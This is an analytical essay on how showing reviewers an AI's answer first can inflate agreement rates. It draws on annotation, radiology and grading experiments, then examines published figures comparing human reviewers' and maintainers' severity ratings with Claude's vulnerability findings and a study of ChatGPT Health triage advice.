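Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's, while the other half only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type accepted more of the AI's values, both correct and incorrect. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. A review form that asks for a written reason only when the reviewer changes the AI's severity rating could also make reviewers more inclined to accept that rating, which would raise the agreement rate.

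Participants who were offered a bonus for accuracy were not clearly more accurate than the others. Half of the participants could win £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or have seemed out of reach, or people may already have been doing their best.

Early mistakes by the AI did not make people more careful either. Participants who saw three wrong values first did about as well on the remaining seven as the other participants, whose first three were all right. Participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were correct, so some may never have noticed the AI's early mistakes.

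Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct values. The researchers could not randomly assign attitudes, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. Still, the result suggests that two firms could report different agreement rates for the same AI because they employ different people.

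An experiment on hiring did include people who worked without an AI. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when they chose between candidates on their own, but followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. The recommendations were simulated and an AI had written the résumés, so real recruiters might behave differently. But the unaided group makes it hard to argue that participants already shared the bias.

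### Experts who see a wrong answer

Experts know more and have more reason to take care, so they might be less swayed by seeing the AI's rating first. One of the clearest tests of this, *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), used AI systems far simpler than today's. It studied parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on. Researchers often create the reference standard for parsers by having people correct a parser's output, because this is faster than starting from nothing.

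The annotators were five students, mostly of linguistics, with two months of training and about five months of practice on a large annotation project. For each of 360 sentences, one of them worked out the grammar from scratch and another corrected the result. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser. Berzak and colleagues did not tell the annotators whether a person or a program had produced what they were correcting. The annotators also had to mark every word as approved or changed, so nobody could approve an answer by overlooking it.

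The score is the share of words for which the parser found both the right link and the right type of link:

| Reference standard | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| A person's work, corrected by another person | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected by a person | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected by a person | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well when people had created the reference standard from scratch. Each gained six or seven points when people had instead created it by correcting that parser's output, and would have appeared to beat the other. Each also gained two or three points when people had corrected the other parser's output, because the two programs tend to make some of the same choices. An AI can therefore benefit even if reviewers saw a different AI's answers.

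Berzak and colleagues also tested whether the extra agreement came from people learning something from the parser. Where the three versions of a sentence differed, its fifth annotator ranked the options without knowing their source. These judges preferred the version that began with a person's work in 57% to 64% of the disagreements. That rose to 74% to 85% when the reviewer had approved a choice that only one parser had made. When both parsers had made the same choice, the judges were almost evenly split, so some of the gain shared by both parsers may reflect equally good answers. But the gain specific to each parser's own output came largely from mistakes that a trained reviewer had let through.

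#### Mammograms and diagnoses

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists on a task closer to severity rating. Radiologists use an ordered scale called BI-RADS to record how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a category they believed came from a new AI product. The suggested category was right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

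| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. Because the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, the drop includes any benefit from the right ones as well as the harm from the wrong ones. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also high for a product a hospital would buy. The last column is the most worrying for anyone designing a validation programme, because a reviewer who repeats the AI's wrong category is recorded as confirming it.

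*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated study, in which 223 healthcare professionals made diagnoses with or without AI advice. Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. Correct advice reportedly raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, but this figure probably refers to odds, because a tenfold rise in probability is possible only if people were right at most 10% of the time without advice. The same review cites evidence that people defer more to an AI when its answer is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and trainees agree with wrong answers more often.

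Medical experiments like these usually take place on paper or a screen. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study of an AI that advises physicians as they talk to a patient, notes that most earlier randomized trials used written cases or structured tasks. A physician with a real patient can ask another question or order a test, which might expose a wrong suggestion, but she may also have less time to think about the suggestion.

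#### Teachers correcting a grade

*Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether experts treat a mistake differently if they think an AI made it. In a preregistered experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, making the proposed grade too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient.

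Every teacher then gave a grade. When the proposal was too harsh, their grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if the proposal was labeled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points if it was labeled as an AI's. That is a gap of 0.2 points, or 14%. After adjusting for differences such as subject and county, Goulas and colleagues put the gap at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposal was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

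The explanation for this pattern is uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the AI label's effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able when it grades harshly, but they also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both the harsh and lenient cases. The difference between the two cases still matters for severity ratings, because security reviewers who behave like these teachers might lower an AI rating that is too high but not raise one that is too low, or the reverse. An overall agreement rate would not reveal either bias.

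The effect of the label was small compared with the errors teachers made whichever label they saw. Even with a list of correct answers, their grades were well over a point from the fair grade. All of them had seen a proposed grade, so the experiment does not show how much of that error came from anchoring rather than their own grading habits.

### When it makes sense to follow the AI

People who follow an AI's answer may be acting sensibly. *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) argues that researchers are too quick to call this a bias. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) used a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People who saw 10 guessed that 25% of African countries were members of the United Nations, while those who saw 65 guessed 45%. The number on the wheel had nothing to do with Africa, so they had no good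 reason to let it affect their answers. An AI's rating, by contrast, usually contains some information about the case.

Collins examines a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI was 85% accurate, and chose practice examples to match. In the first experiment's main task, the AI was only 58% accurate, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its predictions. Workers often followed the reversed predictions, though less often when they had 25 seconds to decide instead of 10. Collins objects that it was reasonable for them to follow the AI given the researchers' credible claim of 85% accuracy, and that doing so turned out badly because the claim was false.

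In a second experiment, people without the AI did better than the others on cases where the AI was wrong but worse where it was right. Overall accuracy was about the same. Collins observes that every change that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones. Beck and colleagues found the same trade-off when comparing sceptics with enthusiasts.

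Collins thinks that people give an AI too little weight more often than too much. He cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians that is consistent with this. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access missed most of the improvement it could have given them. However, these physicians had a tool they could consult, rather than a form with the AI's answer already on it.

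Deferring to a trusted adviser is also a different mental process from anchoring. Suppose an AI rates a flaw critical and a reviewer would have called it medium. If she defers, she accepts "critical" because she trusts the AI and sees no clear reason to object, so the ratings match exactly. If she anchors, she thinks the case through herself but starts from "critical" and stops at "high". Her rating then counts as agreement within one level, which "medium" would not have. Collins notes that the two processes cannot be distinguished in experiments that record only whether people disagreed with the AI.

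His objection applies less well to some of the expert studies. Berzak and colleagues' annotators had no information about the source or accuracy of what they were correcting, and the judges thought the results were worse. The Greek teachers could count the correct answers themselves, so they did not need to trust anyone. Some of the influence in these experiments must therefore have been more than sensible reliance on a good adviser.

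### A good decision and a fair measurement

Even where Collins is right, the rate at which reviewers agree with the AI doesn't measure how good it is if they are following its rating. A reviewer's rating can serve as the final decision about a case or as a check on the AI, and showing reviewers the AI's rating first may improve their decisions while making their ratings useless as a check.

Suppose a reviewer answering yes-or-no questions would be right 70% of the time on her own, an AI is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 36 of every 100 cases, and the AI will be right in about 71% of those disagreements. If she knows this and has no other way of telling who is right, she does best by following the AI every time. Her accuracy then rises from 70% to 85%, and her agreement with the AI rises to 100%.

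Now suppose that the AI is right only 58% of the time, but she still believes it is right 85% of the time and does the same:

| | AI right 85% of the time | AI right 58% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if she has not seen the AI's answer | 64% | 53% |
| Agreement if she always follows the AI | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of her own answers | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy if she always follows the AI | 85% | 58% |

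If the reviewer answers without seeing the AI's answer, the agreement rate is lower for the worse AI. If she follows the AI's answer, the rate is 100% for both AIs, and a developer could not tell the good one from the bad one. The good AI's rate is lower, at 64%, when she answers independently, but only that rate measures how good it is. If she trusts the AI because of a published agreement rate that earlier reviewers produced by following it, the evidence is circular.

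Real reviewers follow an AI only some of the time, so the loss of information is partial, but Schroeder and colleagues' results show that it can still be large. GPT-4 and Llama scored slightly differently against people who had worked alone, but both scored 0.79 against people who had seen their suggestions.

A severity rating from a reviewer who has considered the AI's reasoning may be the best one available to a maintainer deciding what to fix first. But it is the wrong kind of rating for a developer who wants to use the agreement rate to vouch for thousands of unreviewed findings, because those findings will have only the AI's rating. The developer needs to know how good that rating is before a person improves it or goes along with it.

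### The missing experiment on vulnerability severity

No published study appears to have randomly assigned security reviewers to see or not see an AI's severity rating. The closest is *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026), in which 389 people from two crowdworking sites scored vulnerabilities, some with a tool that highlighted important keywords. The tool helped with certain types of flaw and with three metrics, including Scope, but it did not consistently improve accuracy. It could also make people more confident, as the suggestions did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. The tool did not propose ratings, so the study cannot show how often people would have copied them.

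Effect sizes from other fields are a poor guide to how much seeing the AI's rating first sways reviewers at security firms. A crowdworker spends about a minute on a quote, while a professional reviewer may spend hours reproducing a flaw and learn things that the AI's report left out. She also puts her name to a report that a maintainer will read critically. These differences should make her judgment more independent of the AI's rating than that of the people in most of these experiments.

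They probably protect her judgment of whether a flaw exists better than her judgment of how serious it is, which she can't settle by running the program. Beck and colleagues' participants were worst at catching interpretation errors, and people seem to defer more when an answer is hard to verify.

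## Human review of the vulnerabilities found by Claude

In April, May and November 2026, Anthropic published figures on how human reviewers rated Claude's findings. Unlike the participants in the CVSS experiments, these reviewers were professionals who had the code and could run the attack. However, Anthropic chose which findings the reviewers assessed, and each set of figures covers a different selection.

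### April: the first 198 reports

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors matched Claude's severity rating exactly in 89% of 198 reports and came within one level in 98%. The contractors therefore disagreed with Claude on roughly 22 reports, and by more than one level on only about four.

If the 198 reports were a random sample from a much larger set, the 95% confidence interval for exact agreement would be about 84% to 93%. That interval accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic sent its contractors the bugs it considered most severe, so we can't infer from this sample how the contractors would rate the others.

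Before projecting from the 89%, Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be certain how serious the unreviewed findings were. They also wrote that Anthropic might eventually have to relax its requirement for human review, and promised to announce any change in advance.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) called the 89% agreement on severity impressive but incomplete, because Anthropic had not published how often Claude reports a flaw in code that has none. They pointed to research on similar models, in which an AI that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible flaws in code that had already been fixed. High agreement on severity is of little use to a maintainer if most of the reports are false alarms.

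### May: a much lower rate

The May figures weakened that objection. By then, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical, and Anthropic reported that 1,587 (90.6%) were real. The false-alarm rate of 9.4% applies only to findings that Claude rated as serious and that had already passed a check by a second AI agent.

The reviewers confirmed 1,094 of the 1,752 (62.4%) as high or critical, which is hard to reconcile with the April result. The two ratings cannot match exactly if Claude rates a finding high or critical and the reviewer rates it lower or rejects it, so exact agreement on these findings was at most 62.4%. Leaving out the false alarms raises this maximum to 68.9%, still far below the lower bound of April's confidence interval.

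The April reports may have been unusually clear cases, or the reviewers may have become stricter. Either way, the April projection depended on the results holding for the remaining findings, and within seven weeks they no longer held for the serious ones. Anthropic's May projection of nearly 3,900 high and critical flaws allowed for this by using the lower rate.

### November: the severity table

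A table in Anthropic's November 2 dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with the firms' for 1,868 of the 6,376 findings the firms had reviewed. The totals and percentages below are calculated from the table's counts.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total | Firm gave the same rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 | 56% |
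| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 | 96% |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 | 91% |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 | 79% |
| Total | 189 | 1,222 | 402 | 55 | 1,868 | 88% |

Claude's ratings exactly match the firms' for 1,643 findings, or 88.0%. Unrelated ratings with the same frequencies would match 45.8% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.78. Claude's ratings therefore help predict how the firms will rate a finding.

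Agreement within one level is 97.9%, which is much less impressive because unrelated ratings would still agree within one level 90.7% of the time. An AI that rated every finding high would reach 97.1%, because the firms rated only 55 findings low. Its exact agreement would be only 65.4%.

Weighted kappa is 0.77, or 0.73 with squared penalties. It is usually higher than ordinary kappa when most disagreements are small, but here it is slightly lower because Claude and the firm were two or three severity bands apart on 39 findings, including 14 that Claude rated critical and the firm rated low.

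#### Critical ratings

The firms kept 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, or 56% (confidence interval about 51% to 62%). They lowered 110 to high and 22 to medium or low.

The overall rate of 88% is higher than the rate for critical findings, about 56%, because most of the findings are in the high band, where the firms nearly always agreed. A developer with 1,000 unreviewed findings that Claude rated critical would expect 880 to remain critical based on the overall rate, but only about 563 based on the rate for critical findings.

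Claude rated the finding higher than the firms did in 169 of the 225 disagreements. But of the 438 findings that Claude rated medium or low, the firms rated 38 (9%) high or critical. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious, so a dangerous flaw that Claude underrates could wait a long time for review.

### Why 96% of serious ratings held in November

In the November table, 1,373 of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical (96%) stayed in one of those bands, compared with 62.4% in May. Claude may have improved, but the two figures also cover different kinds of findings.

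The May figure includes the false alarms, while the November table has no column for findings the firms rejected. This explains only a small part of the gap, because the May figure is still 68.9% without the false alarms.

The table also covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists flaws that the company has reported to maintainers or plans to report. It includes 1,868 findings, fewer than a third as many as the 6,009 that the firms had confirmed by November. Anthropic had reported almost the same number, 1,862, after a firm's review, so the table probably consists mostly of those. Anthropic reports critical and high findings first. If Claude rates a flaw high and a firm lowers it to medium, the report is likely to wait, and the disagreement may not appear in the table.

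Selective reporting can make the agreement rate look much higher than it was. In a hypothetical case, Claude rates 1,000 real flaws high, and the firms agree about 700 and lower the other 300 to medium. The company then reports 90% of the flaws the firms agreed on and 10% of those they lowered. A table of reported findings would contain 630 agreements and 30 disagreements, an agreement rate of 95%, although the firms had agreed with only 70% of the ratings.

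This effect alone could raise May's 68.9% to 96% only if findings that the firms kept as high or critical were about 11 times as likely to reach the table as those they downgraded. The preference seems to have been much weaker in May. Combined, Anthropic's published counts suggest that by then it had reported about 30% of the reviewed findings that counted as high or critical and about 21% of the other confirmed ones.

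Anthropic may have become more selective after May, but something else probably changed too. The May figures covered only Claude Mythos Preview, while the November data include findings from several Claude models. The other models may rate severity better. The firms may also have changed their standards or come to rely more on Claude's ratings. Anthropic's published totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations. A table of all 6,376 reviewed findings, including the rejected ones, would at least remove the effect of choosing which findings to report.

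There is very little evidence about the least serious findings. In May, Claude had rated 16,817 of its 23,019 candidates (73%) medium or low, but the November table contains 438 findings with those ratings, of which only 34 are low.

### How maintainers rate Claude's findings

A project's maintainers know how people use the software and which attacks they have committed to preventing. In September, Garrity, who works for the security vendor VulnCheck, compared maintainers' severity ratings with Claude's for the ledger findings that had both. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity does not give the number of findings, but the percentages are only possible with at least 117.

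The maintainers kept at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings (51.3 divided by 91.5). The share would be lower if they rated any findings high or critical that Claude did not, but the two percentages do not show how often the ratings matched on individual findings.

Another security vendor, Echo, studied a smaller and earlier group, the 27 findings that had received a CVE identifier by May 22. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* gives the results. Echo compared Claude's ratings with scores from maintainers and from independent CVSS scoring:

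| | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 8 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Maintainers and independent scorers | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

Claude's rating differed from the human reviewers' for 14 of the 27 findings and was higher for 13 of those. Human review confirmed only one of Claude's eight critical ratings. But the totals and individual cases that Echo describes imply that 25 of the 27 ratings (93%) were within one level, which is not far below the firms' 97.9%. Exact agreement was only 48%.

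The same reconstruction shows how many of Claude's high and critical ratings stayed in those two bands:

| Who rated the findings | Findings Claude rated high or critical | Share that stayed high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, May, including false alarms | 1,752 | 62% |
| Reviewers, May, real flaws only | 1,587 | 69% |
| Firms, November table | 1,430 | 96% |
| Maintainers and independent scorers (Echo) | 23 | 70% |
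| Maintainers (VulnCheck) | at least 107 | at most 56% |

The November table is the outlier, but the two vendors' samples are small and have their own selection problems. A maintainer's rating usually comes from a published security advisory, so the samples tend to exclude flaws that a project has not yet dealt with or has fixed without an advisory.

#### Checking the vendors against Anthropic's records

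VulnCheck and Echo sell security products and benefit commercially from attention to the limits of AI-generated findings, but Anthropic's own records broadly support their claims. On November 2, Anthropic's dashboard listed 95 published CVE records, of which 52 (55%) were labeled high or critical severity. That share is close to the 51.3% that Garrity calculated for maintainers, although the list does not show who chose each label.

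According to Echo, Claude underrated only one flaw, which was in jq, a tool for processing data files. Echo's totals make sense only if Claude rated this flaw medium and the other source rated it high, but Anthropic's dashboard lists it as medium. Echo may have used an independent score that was higher than the maintainers' rating, in which case whether Claude made an error depends on whose rating is the reference standard.

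One of VulnCheck's later criticisms is less convincing. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions how the firms' true-positive rate could have risen from 90.8% to 94.2% when Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. But Anthropic's ledger uses "duplicate" for a finding that turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, which does not make it a false positive. Withdrawals are also ambiguous, because Anthropic sometimes withdraws an entry to replace it with an edited version. The duplicates do mean that Claude found fewer separate flaws than the number of candidates suggests.

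#### Temporal and MinIO

Two findings in Echo's analysis show why Claude's ratings can be too high even when it has read the code correctly. Temporal Server runs automated processes, called workflows, and keeps different users' workflows in separate namespaces. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026) reproduces the company's report to Temporal. A request to change many workflows at once specifies the namespace in two places. The code checked one of them but acted on the other. It then passed the command to an internal service that treated every caller as an administrator. In principle, someone could use this to change or delete workflows in another user's namespace.

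Claude rated a flaw in Temporal critical, but Temporal's maintainers gave it a low score of 2.3. Help Net Security explains that an attacker would need to control a namespace that already held a privileged internal credential, and could affect only workflows they already knew about. Claude had found the flaw by reading the code, and Anthropic noted in its report that nobody had yet reproduced it by running the program. The record shows no rating from an outside firm. Temporal had released a fix on April 15, more than three weeks before Anthropic sent the report.

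The other finding was in MinIO, a data storage system. Claude rated it critical, an outside firm rated it high, and MinIO's maintainers settled on medium. An attacker would already need a login token with the highest level of access, and even then the flaw would only let them read data. If this finding had been included in a table comparing Claude's ratings with the firms', it would have counted as agreement within one level, even though both ratings were higher than the maintainers'.

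### What happened when curl checked the reports itself

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, have published two detailed accounts of checking Claude's findings. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote the first on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026). In May, someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview scanned curl's code and sent the project a report listing five security vulnerabilities that the AI itself had "confirmed".

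After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one of the five reported vulnerabilities, as low severity, and judged another to be an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives because they concerned limitations that curl's documentation already describes. The report also listed about twenty bugs that Claude did not consider vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among these, so Claude was much better at finding faults in the code than at judging which of them mattered for security.

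Five findings are too few to estimate a rate. Serious flaws are also probably rarer in curl than in most software, because specialists have audited its code repeatedly and its maintainers had already used several other AI tools to find and fix bugs.

#### Forty-five findings in November

The second account covers a larger group of findings, from a service that relies on maintainers to check them. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors manually validated every report before Anthropic sent it. By May 22, however, Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports, 1,129 of them unvetted, which it said was at maintainers' request. By November, 3,225 of its 5,087 reports had skipped the contractors' review, not always at a maintainer's request. Anthropic's current disclosure policy states that a human researcher has "generally" reviewed each reported finding.

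Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced OSS Scanner, which regularly scans participating projects for free, on October 8. The company said it had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000, and that a shortage of reviewers was holding it back.

curl joined at the end of October. On November 5, an automated email arrived with 45 reported vulnerabilities, which Claude had rated as one medium and 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

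| curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, severity low | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last finding, Claude advised the maintainers to replace correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it was reporting.

Claude had identified a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), which is close to the true-positive rate that the firms reported for their own, mostly more serious, findings. But the maintainers considered only 5 of the 45 (11%) to be vulnerabilities. Anthropic's true-positive rate counts any real bug, so it can exceed 90% even if maintainers don't consider most of the findings to be security problems.

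The severity ratings show even more clearly how much the results depend on which findings a table includes. In a table of only the five confirmed vulnerabilities, Claude's ratings would match curl's for four, or 80% exact agreement. Adding a "none" column for the 40 rejected findings would reduce exact agreement to 4 out of 45, or 9%. Agreement within one level would be 100% in both cases, because "none" is next to "low" on the scale.

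curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have accepted more of these findings a year earlier. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of these. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call the problems vulnerabilities. He added that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

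Anthropic recommends counting the flaws that maintainers have fixed as a more reliable measure than the true-positive rate. That count had reached 629 by November 2. A fix is good evidence that a bug was real, but curl's maintainers also began fixing the bugs that they did not consider vulnerabilities. The number of fixes therefore cannot show whether Claude's severity ratings were right.

### Anthropic's explanation

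Anthropic attributes the differences to project-specific severity rules, which maintainers often apply but Claude does not have access to when it rates a finding. One maintainer may rate a flaw critical that another would rate low. Anthropic says the outside firms tend to give lower ratings than Claude because they take these rules into account.

This fits much of the evidence. Claude's ratings for Temporal and MinIO were too high given what an attacker would need before starting. Those requirements may be clear to someone who runs the software but hard to learn from its code. The part of the disagreement over CVSS scores that comes from differences in context also fits.

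Anthropic's explanation accounts less well for the gap between the firms' ratings and the maintainers'. If the firms already apply each project's rules, their ratings should be close to the maintainers'. Yet the firms in the November table kept 96% of Claude's serious ratings, while the maintainers in VulnCheck's analysis kept at most 56%. Part of the gap may come from selection, because the two percentages cover different sets of findings and some of the findings that maintainers rated never went to a firm. The firms may also know less about each project than Anthropic's explanation implies.

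Some of the missing information is public. The three findings that curl rejected as false positives in May described behaviour that its documentation already covers. Garrity suggests that Claude may be judging severity generically, and that instructions written by a specialist could make its ratings much more accurate. If so, Anthropic could close part of the gap, but the rest would remain because it depends on private knowledge or a maintainer's preferences.

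The explanation also doesn't support the ratings of unreviewed findings. Claude rated those without the project's rules too, and no firm or maintainer has corrected those ratings. If people lower Claude's ratings mainly because of project rules, many of the unreviewed ratings are probably too high for the same reason.

### Whether the firms saw Claude's ratings

Several details of the programme bear on whether the firms see Claude's severity rating before giving their own, but none of them settles it.

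The strongest hint that they do is still the word "re-assess", which Anthropic used in May, but that word could equally describe a second, independent rating.

Some findings have a severity in their titles. In the dashboard's list of CVE records, the title of a flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat begins "Critical vulnerability (cvss 9.8)", and flaws in the publishing system Ghost and the cryptography library wolfSSL have similar titles. A reviewer who received a report under one of these titles would almost certainly see the rating. However, the firms write the final reports for maintainers, so the titles may have been written after the review.

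Hiding Claude's rating would not make the reviews fully blind. Claude had rated more than nine in ten of the findings under review in May as high or critical. A firm that knew Anthropic was sending its most serious findings first could guess the approximate rating of almost any report.

Anthropic's ledger, which the company designed so that outsiders could verify its claims, also cannot show what a reviewer had seen before choosing a severity rating. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a code calculated from the details, including any severity ratings that exist at the time. If anyone changed those details later, the code would no longer match, so a match shows that nobody has altered those ratings since the code was calculated.

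The firms could have copied at most 56% of Claude's critical ratings in the November table, because they changed the rest. They could have copied up to 96% of the high ratings, so the table is only weak evidence against copying there. Of the 132 critical ratings that the firms changed, 110 moved down by only one band. This pattern could arise if Claude's ratings anchored the reviewers, or if the reviewers worked independently and disagreed with Claude only slightly.

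The high overall agreement is somewhat suspicious. The firms matched Claude 88% of the time, well above the ceiling of about 74% estimated for the CVSS users surveyed by Wunder and colleagues. But the firms had more information than those users, which should make them more consistent. The findings in the table were also mostly in one band, and Anthropic's choice of which flaws to report first probably left out many disagreements.

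The May results are the best evidence that the firms were not simply approving Claude's ratings. Of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical, 38% were rejected by reviewers or downgraded below high. Claude's ratings may still have anchored reviewers' judgments in closer cases, but no public evidence shows that this happened.

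## Physician ratings as the standard for AI health advice

Anthropic's reviewers rate a flaw after Claude has rated it, whereas researchers who test AI health advice usually have physicians judge each case's urgency without the AI's help, then compare the AI's answer with theirs. The AI's answers cannot anchor physicians who never see them, but its measured error rate still depends on the physicians' mistakes and on how they handle cases where more than one urgency rating is reasonable.

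### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of its triage advice that began two days later. The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios, including a sore throat, a suspected blood clot and an asthma attack. They wrote two versions of each, for a total of 60 vignettes, or short written cases. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and blood tests.

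The researchers ran each vignette 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether they mentioned a misleading comment about the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four urgency levels each time, which produced 960 responses. The table covers the half of the vignettes for which the physicians accepted only one level.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
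|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | not possible | 65% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | not possible |

The best-known result is the 52% in the last row, or 33 of 64 responses. All 64 came from just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). One referee objected, in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), that the researchers had not really tested the AI 960 times if the variations barely changed its answers.

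The team later tested four classic emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these responses would reduce the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%.

### How the physicians set the answers

One of the researchers collected clinical guidelines for each scenario, citing 58 professional bodies. That researcher and two other physicians on the team then rated the vignettes independently, choosing one level, or two neighbouring levels if both seemed reasonable. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.90. If each pair of levels counts as its own category, this means that two physicians initially gave the same answer for about 92% of the vignettes.

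The published confidence interval, 0.88 to 0.92, looks too narrow for a sample of 60. An interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.97 would be more realistic, but even its lower end is high. By comparison, nurses rating written ESI cases matched the official answer only about 60% of the time.

However, the three physicians belonged to the same research team and used the same guidelines, which one of them had chosen. Their agreement shows that they interpreted those guidelines in the same way, but it is weaker evidence that other physicians would have chosen the same levels.

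The physicians settled the final answers by consensus, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They accepted one triage level for each of 30 "clear" vignettes and two for each of 30 "edge" vignettes. The researchers kept the edge vignettes and counted either accepted level as correct.

ChatGPT Health gave an accepted answer in 96% of responses to edge cases and 66% of responses to clear ones. The comparison is misleading because physicians accepted two of the four urgency levels for edge cases but only one for clear cases, so random choices would be right 50% and 25% of the time. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent accepted level in 61% of its responses to edge cases. Its accuracy on those cases would have been 61% if the physicians had accepted only that level, and about 35% if they had accepted only the more urgent one.

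### Moving one case up or down

The patient in the asthma scenario is 36 years old and has been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. In the version with test results, the patient's oxygen is slightly low, their peak flow (a measure of how fast they can breathe out) is 62% of their personal best, and their blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider this combination a sign of impending respiratory failure, although the patient can still speak in full sentences.

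The physicians chose level D. ChatGPT Health gave level C in 28 of 32 responses, and these 28 make up most of the 33 emergencies it missed. The next table shows how its under-triage rate would change if the physicians had placed contested cases one level higher or lower.

| Change to the reference standard | Emergency responses | Under-triaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 33 | 52% |
| Asthma without test results moves down to C | 48 | 18 | 38% |
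| Both asthma vignettes move down to C | 32 | 5 | 16% |
| All 24 vignettes accepted as C or D move up to D | 448 | 314 | 70% |

ChatGPT Health's answers are the same in every row, but changing the correct level for a single scenario reduces its error rate by more than two-thirds. The last row is extreme but not absurd, because the vignettes accepted as C or D include suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the upper digestive tract, which another panel might well have classed as emergencies.

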